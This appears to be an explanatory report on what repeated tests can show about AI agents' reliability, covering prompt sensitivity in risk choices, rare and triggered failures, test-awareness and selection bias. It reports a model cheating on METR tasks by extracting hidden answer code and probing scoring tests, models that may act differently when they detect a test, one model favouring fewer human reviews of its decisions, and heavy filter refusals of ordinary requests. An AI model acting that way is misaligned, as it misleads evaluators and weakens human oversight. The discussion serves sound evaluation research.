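The basic test was a choice between a sure amount and a gamble. The gamble had a 50% chance of paying 20 "Tokens" (an invented currency, not pieces of text) and otherwise paid nothing, so it was worth 10 on average. The sure amount ranged from 5 to 15, and each model faced each of the 11 choices 50 times. The researchers used the answers to estimate each model's certainty equivalent, the sure amount at which it would choose either option half the time. A risk-averse model has a low certainty equivalent, because it will give up some average payoff to avoid the gamble. A model that prefers the gamble to a sure 9 Tokens, but prefers a sure 10 to the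 gamble, gets an estimate of about 9.5, which counts as risk-neutral here.

They then changed the prompt in dozens of ways that should not affect the choice. In 37 versions they rewrote it in a different form, such as legal language, game-show patter or a table. In another 31 they added sentences, such as "It is a Tuesday" or a remark that the user's poker group would see the answer. They also changed the order of the options, the format of the answer, and whether the model saw the 11 sure amounts together or separately.

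| Change to the prompt | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (repetition only) | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.312 |
| Different form | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.860 |
| Added sentence | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.907 |
| Option order | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.950 |
| Together or separate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.459 |
| Answer format | 0.185 | 0.022 | 0 | 0.431 |

All the figures are in Tokens. The first row gives a standard deviation and the others give the largest difference between certainty equivalents, so a larger number means a less stable model. (One passage in the paper treats larger numbers as more stable and describes Opus 5 as the most stable of the four.) The rows for different forms and added sentences exclude the 20% of versions furthest from the rest, so a few rewordings may have had an effect even where the figure is zero.

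Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 barely varied, and GPT-5.6 Sol looked risk-neutral. Another test used gambles in dollars, with average payoffs from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10, but it valued a gamble with an average payoff of $10 million the same as a sure $9.2 million, a gap of about 8%. For Gemini, the gap grew from about 5% to about 15%. Two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk neutrality at every stake.

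The dollar prompt, unlike the Token prompt, included the gamble's average payoff and asked the model to explain its reasoning. This could explain why Gemini was risk-neutral with Tokens but slightly risk-averse at $10. It cannot explain why Gemini became more risk-averse as the stakes rose, because only the amounts changed.

The next test changed who would receive the Tokens. Gemini's certainty equivalent was 9.50 when it chose for itself or for another AI system, and 9.10 when it chose for a person. It fell by another 0.67 when the prompt added that each Token was worth $10 to that person. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, went from 9.60 for itself to 7.76 for a person. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at 9.50 whoever benefited and whatever the Tokens were worth. GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour carried over to new beneficiaries but not to higher stakes, and repeating the original prompt could not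 have revealed either fact.

Finally, Mikaelson and colleagues wrote 13 realistic scenarios, such as a choice between a traditional crop and an experimental one. Most models were close to risk-neutral in most scenarios. Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six, meaning its certainty equivalent was more than 20% below the average payoff. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini were strongly risk-averse in only one, where a teachers' pension fund manager chooses between a steady return and an even chance of 12% or 2% a year.

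The researchers also compared the 13 scenarios and eight versions of the Token game with gambles that had similar numbers but no story. The context made almost no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol's choices in 20 of these 21 conditions, with the pension fund as the exception. Someone who had tested only the other 20 would have had good evidence for predicting, wrongly, that context would also make little difference when the model managed investments.

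Results for one version of a model can also fail to hold for the next. Opus 5 refused none of the 17,750 requests in this part of the study, which puts the upper limit on its refusal rate for that mix of prompts below 0.02%. Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused 33% of the same requests in the scenarios about people and 70% in those about AI systems. In a scenario about how many decisions an AI system may make without human review, it refused 89% of requests when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. The refusals seem to have come from a safety filter that gave no reason.

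### One rule behind many choices

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that models choose consistently when they apply a single rule. For these gambles, the rule would be to calculate each gamble's average payoff and choose the one with the higher average. The calculation gives the same answer whether the prompt is written like a legal document or a game show, so a model that uses it will not vary much.

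OpenAI's successive models fit this pattern. The certainty equivalent in the Token game rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, as the models became steadier. Earlier models were also closer to risk-neutral when they saw all the choices together or wrote out their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier.

But a model can be consistent without maximising the average payoff. In three scenarios where a bad result had a fixed consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, models were risk-averse, yet rewording moved their certainty equivalents by only 1% to 6% of the possible range. In three others, where the bad result was just a lower number, such as fewer trips, rewording moved them by 15% to 24%. The researchers tentatively suggest that a stated consequence leaves only one sensible rule to follow, while in the other scenarios the model chooses afresh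 each time whether to be cautious.

Six scenarios are not much evidence for this. The researchers also examined the models' written reasoning. When models chose the higher average payoff, the share of replies that ignored the story and went straight to the numbers rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. The researchers acknowledge, though, that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its choice.

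If the hypothesis is right, it supplies some of the background knowledge that Mill had in mind. It gives a reason to expect the same behaviour wherever the model treats a situation as an arithmetic problem, and a reason to doubt it wherever something else might determine the model's choice. The dollar test already shows one limit, because GPT-5.6 Sol was not risk-neutral at $10 million, as it would have been if it always chose the larger average payoff. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore do not conclude that the model maximises average payoffs as a general policy.

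They also warn that a model's choices between lotteries may not predict what it does as an agent in situations that matter for safety. They cite earlier work in which models' stated preferences did not correlate strongly with their behaviour as agents. Models may also respond differently to prompts that look like tests, as *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) reports for one small model.

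### When agreement does carry over

Some tests can support a forecast about new conditions. In the gamble study, 20 of the 21 conditions agreed for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who had seen any ten of those 20 and predicted agreement in the other conditions would have been right about nearly all of them.

Agreement across varied conditions supports the similarity premise because it rules out possible causes. Mill called this the method of agreement: if several cases have only one circumstance in common, that circumstance is probably connected to the result. Suppose the agent declines to delete records, emails, invoices and backups, whether the request is polite or curt, and whether it stands alone or is one step in a long job. If only some of the requests mention customers, that mention cannot explain all the refusals. Every request lacks a confirmation, but every request also asks for a deletion,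 so the agent may refuse all deletions. Adding a confirmation and changing nothing else would test this, which is Mill's method of difference.

For the same number of runs, varied conditions also give a more precise estimate of the agent's average, but the choice of what to vary matters. The dozens of rewordings in the Token game changed almost everything about the prompt except the size of the stakes, so they could not show that the stakes mattered too.

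Knowing the mechanism can justify a forecast with even fewer runs. If the database software itself blocks unconfirmed deletions, one test is enough to check that the block is switched on, and the owner can expect it to work however a request is worded. Knowing the mechanism also helps the owner see where the forecast stops applying. Emails are probably in a different system, so the owner would need to find out whether that system has its own block.

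Behaviour that changes with the conditions is not always a fault. Mikaelson and colleagues note that different situations may call for different attitudes to risk, although a model that adapts to context is harder to predict from a benchmark. In the pension scenario, Opus 5 argued that a shortfall would harm retired teachers more than a surplus would help them, which is a reasonable concern for a fund manager. In the scenario about human review, GPT-5.6 Sol compared the gamble's average of 45 unreviewed decisions in every 100 with a guaranteed 34 and chose the gamble. Opus 5 turned down the same gamble even when the guaranteed number was 14, arguing that review catches its errors. GPT-5.6 Sol was easier to forecast in these scenarios, but many owners would prefer Opus 5's choice.

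## Can a clean record rule out rare or triggered failures?

An agent that wrongly deletes customer records in one run out of 1,000 will pass a ten-run test 99% of the time. If companies then send it a million such requests, it will wrongly delete records about 1,000 times.

Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million with 95% confidence takes about three million clean runs, by the rule of three. At ten minutes each, those trials would take 57 years if run one after another, or three weeks if run at once on a thousand copies of the agent.

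### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software runs for about ten billion hours, on average, before it fails. Testing one copy until it failed would take an average of 1.1 million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years to produce the first failure. They thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

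In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to show a probability of at least R = 1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ of driving a mile without a death. Showing this with 95% confidence would take ln 0.05 / ln R, or 275 million, death-free miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating a death rate of this size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million injury-free miles would be enough for the same test on injuries.

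Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how long software is likely to keep running after t₀ hours without a failure. For an observer who knows nothing else about the software, the chance that it runs another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After a thousand hours without a failure, it therefore has an even chance of running another thousand, but only about a 0.1% chance of running another million.

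Repairing a system after each failure improves its reliability less and less. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command-and-control system whose engineers repaired it after every failure. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was 1,054. Total running time had increased almost twelvefold but the estimate less than fourfold, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

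A repair can introduce a new fault, so clean runs from before the repair are weaker evidence about the repaired system. The same is true when an evaluator edits an agent's prompt after a failure and retests the agent.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argue that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on the evidence available about it. They reject other writers' reading of the 1993 paper as setting a fixed limit, often a failure probability of one in 10,000 or 100,000 per use. They add that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible, which makes other doubts more important, such as whether the simulation and the grader are correct. A developer might run three million tests on copies of a customer database, but if the copies lack something that triggers deletions in the real one, a clean record would be misleading.

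### How earlier evidence can reduce the testing needed

The calculation of 275 million miles uses only the cars' driving record. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, object that developers have other evidence before a car reaches the road. For example, a car may have a separate safety system that only has to bring it to a stop, which is simple enough for engineers to check by conventional methods.

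A Bayesian calculation can use such evidence, but it ordinarily needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and few people could justify them all. Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor only for a target failure rate ε, the probability θ that the car already meets it, and a floor below which no car's failure rate could fall. Many priors fit these three values. The method, called conservative Bayesian inference, uses the prior that gives the least confidence in the car's safety after the test.

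Suppose the assessor wants to show that the failure rate is at most p, which is higher than ε. If the test produces no failures, the least favourable prior puts the whole probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. After n clean miles, the odds that the car is safe enough are approximately

θ/(1 − θ) × e^(n(p − ε)).

The table applies this formula to the American death rate, with a target a hundred times safer than human drivers.

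| Confidence before testing that the cars meet the target | Death-free miles needed for 95% confidence that they are as safe as human drivers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 94% | 18 million |

Earlier evidence can greatly reduce the driving needed, but only when it already provides most of the confidence. An assessor who starts at 10% confidence needs more miles than the RAND calculation requires. Waymo's cars had driven over 20 million miles by 2020, but a death-free record of 20 million miles would raise an assessor's confidence only from 90% to 92%.

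The starting confidence also needs evidence. One source is the history of similar products, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are. Even if a development method had worked for all ten earlier products, Laplace's rule gives only an 11/12 chance that it will work for the next, assuming no other information.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Strigini (2025) accepts the RAND conclusion when the only evidence is miles driven without an accident. He thinks it is more realistic to ask what the driving adds to earlier evidence, but says strong claims remain hard to prove with either approach.

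The method also depends on how much detail the record contains. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied software that decides whether to override a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre. This software can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. If the log counts failures without recording their type, even a cautious analysis can make the software look safer than the evidence justifies. Similarly, a log of the deletion agent's failures should separate unconfirmed deletions from refusals to carry out confirmed ones.

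### Does shallow sampling underestimate risk?

In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) argues that safety benchmarks run each prompt too few times. In the first phase, he gave a small open model, Gemma-3N-E4B-it, the same safety prompts 100 times each at several temperatures. Across all prompts, the failure rate was about 5.5% at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1. Failures included harmful answers and answers to requests the model should have refused.

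Broadwater reports that the estimated failure rate started near zero with few samples and levelled off only after many more. He concludes that shallow sampling systematically underestimates risk. But the share of failures in a random sample has no downward bias, however small the sample is. For a prompt with a true failure rate of 5.5%, the number of runs affects the chance of seeing a failure and leaves the average estimate unchanged:

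| Runs of the prompt | Chance of at least one failure | Average estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 43% | 5.5% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 5.5% |

If a prompt rarely fails, three runs usually give an estimated failure rate of zero, which is too low. Occasionally they give 33% or more, which is far too high. These errors balance on average, so an evaluator who runs many prompts three times each and averages the results will get about the right overall rate. The estimate becomes biased if the evaluator selects the prompts with no failures and treats their failure rate as zero.

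A curve that rises from zero could result from luck in the first few samples, or from plotting the share of prompts that had failed at least once, which cannot fall. Broadwater's second phase does not fit the claim that small samples give rates near zero. He ran about 225 prompts three times each on four models at temperature 0, and the average failure rate was 14.4%. That phase used different prompts and more models, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 5.5%.

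The second phase also shows that failures were concentrated in certain prompts. If every combination of model and prompt had failed 14.4% of the time, about 63% of the combinations would have passed all three runs, but 82% did, and several prompts failed all three. This is unsurprising at temperature 0, where repeated runs are often nearly identical.

A pooled rate of 5.5% can therefore describe different kinds of models. Suppose an evaluator has 200 prompts. One model fails on 11 of them every time and never fails on the others. Another fails 5.5% of the time on every prompt. Running each prompt once would find all 11 of the first model's failing prompts, which the developer could then work on. The second model would also fail about 11 times, but mostly on different prompts if the test were repeated. Someone who picked one prompt at random and ran it ten times would see a clean record 94.5%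 of the time with the first model and 57% of the time with the second.

Concentration also affects how precise the rates are. Broadwater calls the temperature differences statistically stable because there are many samples, but 100 samples of one prompt may provide little more information about other prompts than one sample does. He doesn't report the number of prompts in the first phase or any confidence intervals. The rise with temperature may still be real, since using the same prompts at each temperature removes much of the variation between prompts from the comparison. Results for individual prompts would help settle this.

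His practical advice is better supported than his claim about bias. An evaluator does need to run a prompt many times to learn whether it sometimes fails. When Broadwater sampled the second set of prompts 20 to 100 times each, depending on temperature, he found prompts that models sometimes refused and sometimes complied with.

### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

Recording 100 clean runs only as passes discards information about how close the model came to failing in each one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use that information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to forecast failures in much larger numbers of requests. For each request, they measure the elicitation probability, the probability that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. Since a language model computes a probability for every token, someone with access to those probabilities can calculate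 the chance of a specific harmful answer without seeing the model write it.

Most of the danger usually comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one request in n reaches or exceeds. An evaluator who tests 1,000 requests can estimate Q(100) directly, but has to extrapolate to estimate Q(100,000).

Jones and colleagues do this with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. They assume the highest scores follow the tail of a Gumbel distribution, one of three standard shapes for extreme values. In that tail, the score at Q(n) rises in a straight line with ln n, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

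Suppose Q(100) is 10⁻⁸ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁴, so the exponent halves when n grows tenfold. If the line continues, it halves again with each further factor of ten, making Q(10,000) 10⁻² and Q(100,000) 10⁻¹. A test of 1,000 requests would probably produce no harmful response, but we could still predict from it that 100,000 requests should include one with a 10% chance of producing a harmful response.

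Many small probabilities can also add up to a large risk, even if no single request is dangerous. If each of 100,000 requests has a one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful response, the chance of at least one harmful response is 63%.

To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for dangerous information about each of 19 chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale). A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250 and forecast too low 72% of the time.

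Despite these large errors, the forecasts provide information that a clean record doesn't. In another test, the researchers forecast how often a request's elicitation probability would exceed a certain threshold. Too few requests in the evaluation had crossed that threshold to measure the frequency directly. With 1,000 test requests, the forecasts were off by a factor of about six on average. The bell-curve method was off by a factor of about 10,000, because a modest error in the shape of the tail becomes a huge error in the frequency of rare events.

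A model can give the same information in many ways, so the probability of one exact sentence is an imperfect measure of harm. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues instead sampled at least 100 responses to each request and looked for a telling keyword. They correctly forecast whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50% in three cases out of four. This version can't extrapolate from a test with no failures, such as ten refusals, because a request with no observed failures has an estimated probability of zero, for which the score is undefined.

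The forecasts also assume that requests in use come from the same distribution as those in the test, and that the test is large enough to reach the tail where the straight line holds. Jones and colleagues did not test the forecasts on a changed distribution of requests, and they note that attackers may adapt their requests to the model. Their largest extrapolation covered three orders of magnitude. They expect the method to work for billions of requests, but did not check this because generating that many for comparison would cost too much.

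### Failures that need a trigger

A failure can be rare because the agent occasionally makes a bad random draw, or because it always fails on an unusual input. Butler and Finelli describe ordinary software failures in the second way. Given its internal state, a program answers each input either correctly or incorrectly, and failures seem random only because the inputs arrive unpredictably. Littlewood and Strigini add that software usually fails because of a specific, non-obvious combination of events. Engineers who test a bridge with more weight than it will ever carry can expect it to hold lighter loads, but software that passes its tests may still fail on inputs between or below the tested ones.

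AI agents can fail rarely at random or only when something triggers the failure. Suppose one agent has a one-in-2,000 chance of wrongly deleting records on every request. A second agent wrongly deletes them whenever the request contains a forwarded email thread, which happens in one request out of 2,000. A third does so only when the request mentions a product that the company will launch next year. The table gives the chance that each agent's fault appears at least once in 10,000 runs, when the runs either repeat one ordinary prompt or use requests drawn at random from last year's log.

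| Cause of the failure | 10,000 runs of one ordinary prompt | One run each of 10,000 logged requests |
|---|---|---|
| Random, on any request | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Forwarded email thread | 0% | 99.3% |
| Next year's product | 0% | 0% |

The first two agents would do the same amount of damage in ordinary use. Repeating the ordinary prompt cannot reveal the second agent's fault, however many times the evaluator repeats it, because that prompt never contains the trigger. Testing logged requests can find the fault because the trigger appears in the log as often as in use. The third agent's trigger has not appeared anywhere yet, so even a perfect random sample of past requests cannot contain it.

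An attacker who learns that a forwarded email makes the agent delete records can include one in every request. Last year, one in 2,000 requests contained this trigger, but that rate would then no longer help predict how often the agent will fail.

Evaluators can search for triggers directly, by optimising prompts to produce a failure or by training the model to show the behaviour. Jones and colleagues point out that these searches can find inputs so strange that they would never occur in use. They can also miss real triggers if they search the wrong kind of input. An unsuccessful search is therefore some evidence against the triggers it could have found, and the strength of that evidence depends on how well the search finds known faults.

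### When the trigger is the test itself

A system may behave differently when it detects signs that it is being tested. A clean record is then especially hard to interpret, because those signs may be present in every test run and absent in use. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and fully switched on the pollution controls only during those tests. Repeating the official test would have produced a pass every time.

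Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model could come to respond to signs of a test without anyone intending it. Its training text may include descriptions of safety tests, and its developers may have trained it on similar ones. In the deletion test, the signs might be customers with obviously invented names, a database called "sandbox", or a request that seems designed to get the agent to break a rule. The small model in *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* responded differently to test-like prompts, although this is weak evidence of how strongly today's larger models react.

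The effect on a test depends on how often the agent recognises it. Suppose the agent never deletes records when it thinks it is being tested, but deletes them 20% of the time when it thinks the situation is real. If it recognises 90% of test runs, it will fail only 2% of them, and there is an 82% chance that ten runs will all be clean. Several hundred runs would almost certainly include a failure, but the estimated rate would still be about 2%, a tenth of the rate in real use. If the agent recognised every test run, testing would never reveal the problem, however many runs there were.

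An agent that recognises a test may behave better, worse or no differently. It might, for example, delete records more readily because it assumes that the database is fake, in which case the test would overstate the danger. An evaluator therefore has to find out whether the agent believes it is being tested and whether that belief changes its actions.

Some models write out their reasoning, and an evaluator can search it for remarks about being tested. Such remarks are a useful warning, but finding none is weaker evidence, because the written reasoning may leave out what influenced the action. The evaluator can also change one sign of a test at a time, for example by replacing invented names with realistic ones and keeping the request the same. If the agent's deletion rate changes, the names matter, but if it doesn't, the agent may still be responding to another sign that is present in both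 versions.

Comparing test results with records of real use removes the need to guess which signs matter. If the agent declines unconfirmed deletions 99.9% of the time in tests but 98% of the time in comparable real requests, the test is unrepresentative in some way, whether or not the agent recognised it as a test. The comparison requires someone to check the real outcomes as carefully as the test outcomes, and it comes too late to prevent the first wrongful deletions. An owner can limit that damage by giving the agent a copy of the database at first, or by having a person approve each deletion, as long as these precautions do not look like a test to the agent.

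## How do selection, stopping and comparison inflate a perfect record?

The 74% lower bound for ten successes in ten runs also assumes that the evaluator decided on ten runs beforehand and would have reported them whatever the results. If the evaluator picked these ten runs from a larger collection, stopped because the results looked good, or left some runs out, the bound can be too high even if every run was independent and graded correctly.

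### One perfect task out of twenty

An agent with an 80% success rate completes ten runs of a task without a failure 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Suppose an evaluator runs it ten times on each of 20 tasks, and its success rate is 80% on all of them. The chance of a perfect record on at least one task is 90% (1 − (1 − 0.107)²⁰), and on average about two tasks will have one. A developer who tries 20 equally good prompts, ten runs each, has the same 90% chance of finding one to keep that scored ten out of ten.

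Selection is less misleading when the agent's true success rate differs between tasks. If the agent succeeds 95% of the time on ten of the tasks and 70% of the time on the other ten, about six tasks will end with perfect records, nearly all of them from the easier group. The average success rate on those six is about 94%, so a score of 100% overstates it by 6 points instead of 20. The evaluator can't tell from the perfect records alone whether the tasks differ in this way.

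A reader who knows how many tasks the evaluator tried can adjust the bound with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% risk of error among the tasks. With 20 tasks, each gets 0.25%, and the lower bound for ten successes in ten trials falls from 74% to 0.0025^(1/10), or 55%. The corrected bounds hold for all 20 tasks at once with at least 95% confidence, so they cover whichever task the evaluator picks. A reader who hears only about the perfect task can't make this correction, which is one reason to report every run.

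The evaluator can also run the selected task again. The ordinary bound applies to ten fresh runs if their number is fixed beforehand, because nobody chose them for their results. An agent with an 80% success rate would average eight successes in the fresh set and repeat its perfect record only 11% of the time. The fresh runs have to be counted separately, because pooling the ten selected successes with eight out of ten fresh ones gives 18 out of 20, or 90%, which is still above the true 80%.

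The top score on a leaderboard is a selected result too. Each score is an average over a limited set of tasks, so it contains some luck, and the model in first place has usually had more good luck than average. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of this effect for 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified. They drew 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats, ranked the entries on those tasks, and measured how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full set. They averaged this excess over 5,000 draws and scaled it down because scores on 500 tasks contain less luck.

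The estimate was 0.9 percentage points, which lowers the two tied leaders' scores from 79.2% to 78.3%. That correction is small, but seven of the 13 increases in the benchmark's top score in 2025 were smaller.

To check the method, Xu and colleagues split the tasks of each of 14 benchmarks in half 200 times. Each time, they found the leader on one half and rescored it on the other. The correction reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. Luck matters more in these tests than on the full benchmarks, because each half has fewer tasks. The correction covers only the entries on the leaderboard, so it would not adjust for a developer who ran an agent five times and submitted the best score.

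*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds that when a tuning procedure picks the best-scoring configuration, reporting that score introduces a consistent upward bias. Adding a Wald interval did not remove the bias, because the interval was centred on the same inflated score.

### Running until the streak appears

An evaluator who keeps testing until an agent succeeds ten times in a row will eventually get that streak from any agent with a steady success rate above zero. If the success rate is p, the first such streak takes an average of (1 − p¹⁰)/((1 − p)p¹⁰) runs to complete.

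| Success rate | Average runs until ten successes in a row |
|---|---|
| 90% | 19 |
| 80% | 42 |
| 70% | 115 |
| 50% | 2,046 |

At ten minutes per run, an agent that fails one time in five would produce the streak after about seven hours. The evaluator might not intend to mislead anyone. Someone who fixes a small bug in the test after each failure and restarts the count is following the same procedure, unless the fixes change the success rate.

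Keeping every run doesn't solve the problem if the evaluator decides when to stop by looking at the results. Suppose the evaluator wants to show that the success rate is above 80%, and after each run checks whether an exact test at the 5% level supports the claim. The test supports it after 14 runs with no failures, 22 runs with one failure, and more with each further failure. The last column gives the chance that an agent has passed by that point if its success rate is exactly 80%, which would make the claim false.

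| Runs so far | Failures allowed | Chance of having passed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 4.4% |
| 22 | 1 | 7.0% |
| 30 | 2 | 8.6% |
| 37 | 3 | 9.8% |

Each check has an error rate below 5%, but the chance of at least one error keeps rising as the evaluator makes more checks. The effect is larger with several systems. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and an evaluator who looked at the ranking 200 times. Standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false statement about the ranking in 30% to 51% of the simulations, depending on the method.

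### Intervals that survive constant checking

Statisticians have developed intervals for evaluators who want to check results during testing. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) defines a 95% confidence sequence as a series of ranges, one after each observation, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is guaranteed to have that chance of containing the true value only at a sample size or stopping time fixed in advance. Because the guarantee for a confidence sequence covers every range, it holds whenever the evaluator stops, and *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) makes no assumption about why the evaluator stopped.

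One way to build such a sequence uses an imaginary gambler. A bookmaker offers odds that would be fair if a candidate success rate θ were correct. If θ is 50%, for example, each unit bet on the right outcome pays back two. The gambler starts with one unit and, before each run, divides all the money between success and failure according to Laplace's rule of succession, betting half on success before the first run, two-thirds after one success, three-quarters after two, and so on.

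If θ is correct, the gambler cannot expect to make money. Ville's inequality then implies that the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, however long the betting continues. The evaluator can therefore rule out a candidate rate as soon as the gambler betting against it reaches 20 units.

After n successes in n runs, the gambler has 1/((n + 1)θⁿ) units. For ten successes and θ = 50%, that is 93 units, which is more than 20, so the evaluator rules out 50%. For θ = 70% it is 3.2 units, so 70% remains possible. Setting the amount equal to 20 and solving for θ gives a lower limit of (0.05/(n + 1))^(1/n), which is 58% for ten successes in ten runs.

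*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) uses a simpler and much more cautious formula. It divides the 5% risk among all possible sample sizes, with a share of δₙ = 0.3/(π²n²) for sample size n. After n clean runs, the lower limit is 1 − √(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n)).

| Clean runs | Number of runs fixed beforehand | Constant checking, gambler | Constant checking, simpler formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 58% | 34% |
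| 20 | 86% | 74% | 50% |
| 50 | 94% | 87% | 65% |
| 100 | 97% | 93% | 74% |

With the gambler's method, an evaluator needs 20 clean runs to support the same claim that ten support when the number is fixed beforehand. Someone who can do only ten runs should therefore fix the number and wait for all the results. Checking after every run is more useful when runs are expensive and a clear answer might come early. For example, *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) applies confidence sequences to benchmarks so that an evaluator can stop asking questions once the estimate is accurate enough.

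A confidence sequence lets the evaluator choose when to stop, but not which runs to count. Someone who needed 42 runs to get a streak of ten successes has to include all 42. Khosravi and Huo's method for ranking models has similar conditions. It uses hypothetical bets on one model outscoring another. The evaluator can check the results after every item, but has to fix the set of models in advance and cannot use earlier results to choose the next item.

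### Leaving runs out

Evaluators often have good reasons to discard a run, such as a server crash, but the choice can change the result a lot. Suppose the database returns an error in three of the ten runs of the deletion test, and the other seven end in refusals. If the errors count as failures, the record is seven out of ten and the lower bound is 39%. If the evaluator drops them, the record is seven out of seven and the bound is 65%. If the evaluator replaces them with three new runs that also end in refusals, the record is ten out of ten and the bound is 74%.

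Dropping runs that end in errors is harmless if the errors are unrelated to the agent's behaviour. But suppose the agent deletes the records in 30% of runs and refuses in the rest, and half of the deletions overload the database and crash the run. An evaluator who drops the crashed runs will measure a refusal rate of about 82%, when the true rate is 70%. The chance of ten refusals in ten scored runs rises from 3% to 14%.

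A case from June 2026 shows how large the effect can be. METR, a research non-profit, summarises a model's ability with its time horizon, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A 50% time horizon of two hours means that the model should succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours, however long the model takes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long experts need for each of over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and runs the agent six times on each. It then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50%.

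METR (2026) detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task did not allow. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests METR would use to score it.

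METR usually counts cheating as failure, and under that rule the estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the cheating runs raised the estimate to 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). Counting them as successes raised it to over 270 hours.

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement, because the result depended so heavily on how it detected and treated the cheating. Two of the figures are also far above 16 hours, beyond which METR considers measurements with its current tasks unreliable. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The 11.3-hour figure has the advantage of using a rule that was already standard. But that rule treats a model that cheats on a task as unable to solve it honestly, which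 may be wrong, and any cheating that the reviewers missed counts as success. METR adds that the prompt and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. It therefore relied on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge how capable the model was.

Excluding tasks can have a similar effect to excluding runs. In March, METR (2026) recalculated its results without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Most models' 50% time horizons hardly changed, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40% because it had done well, seemingly legitimately, on a few public tasks.

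An evaluator can guard against this by writing down beforehand which events make a run invalid, and having someone apply that rule without seeing the outcomes. Unexpected problems will still come up. The evaluator can then publish the result under each reasonable rule, as METR did, so that readers can see how much it depends on the choice of rule. For the deletion test, the evaluator would report the three database errors and give the lower bound with them counted as failures.

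### Ten out of ten against seven out of ten

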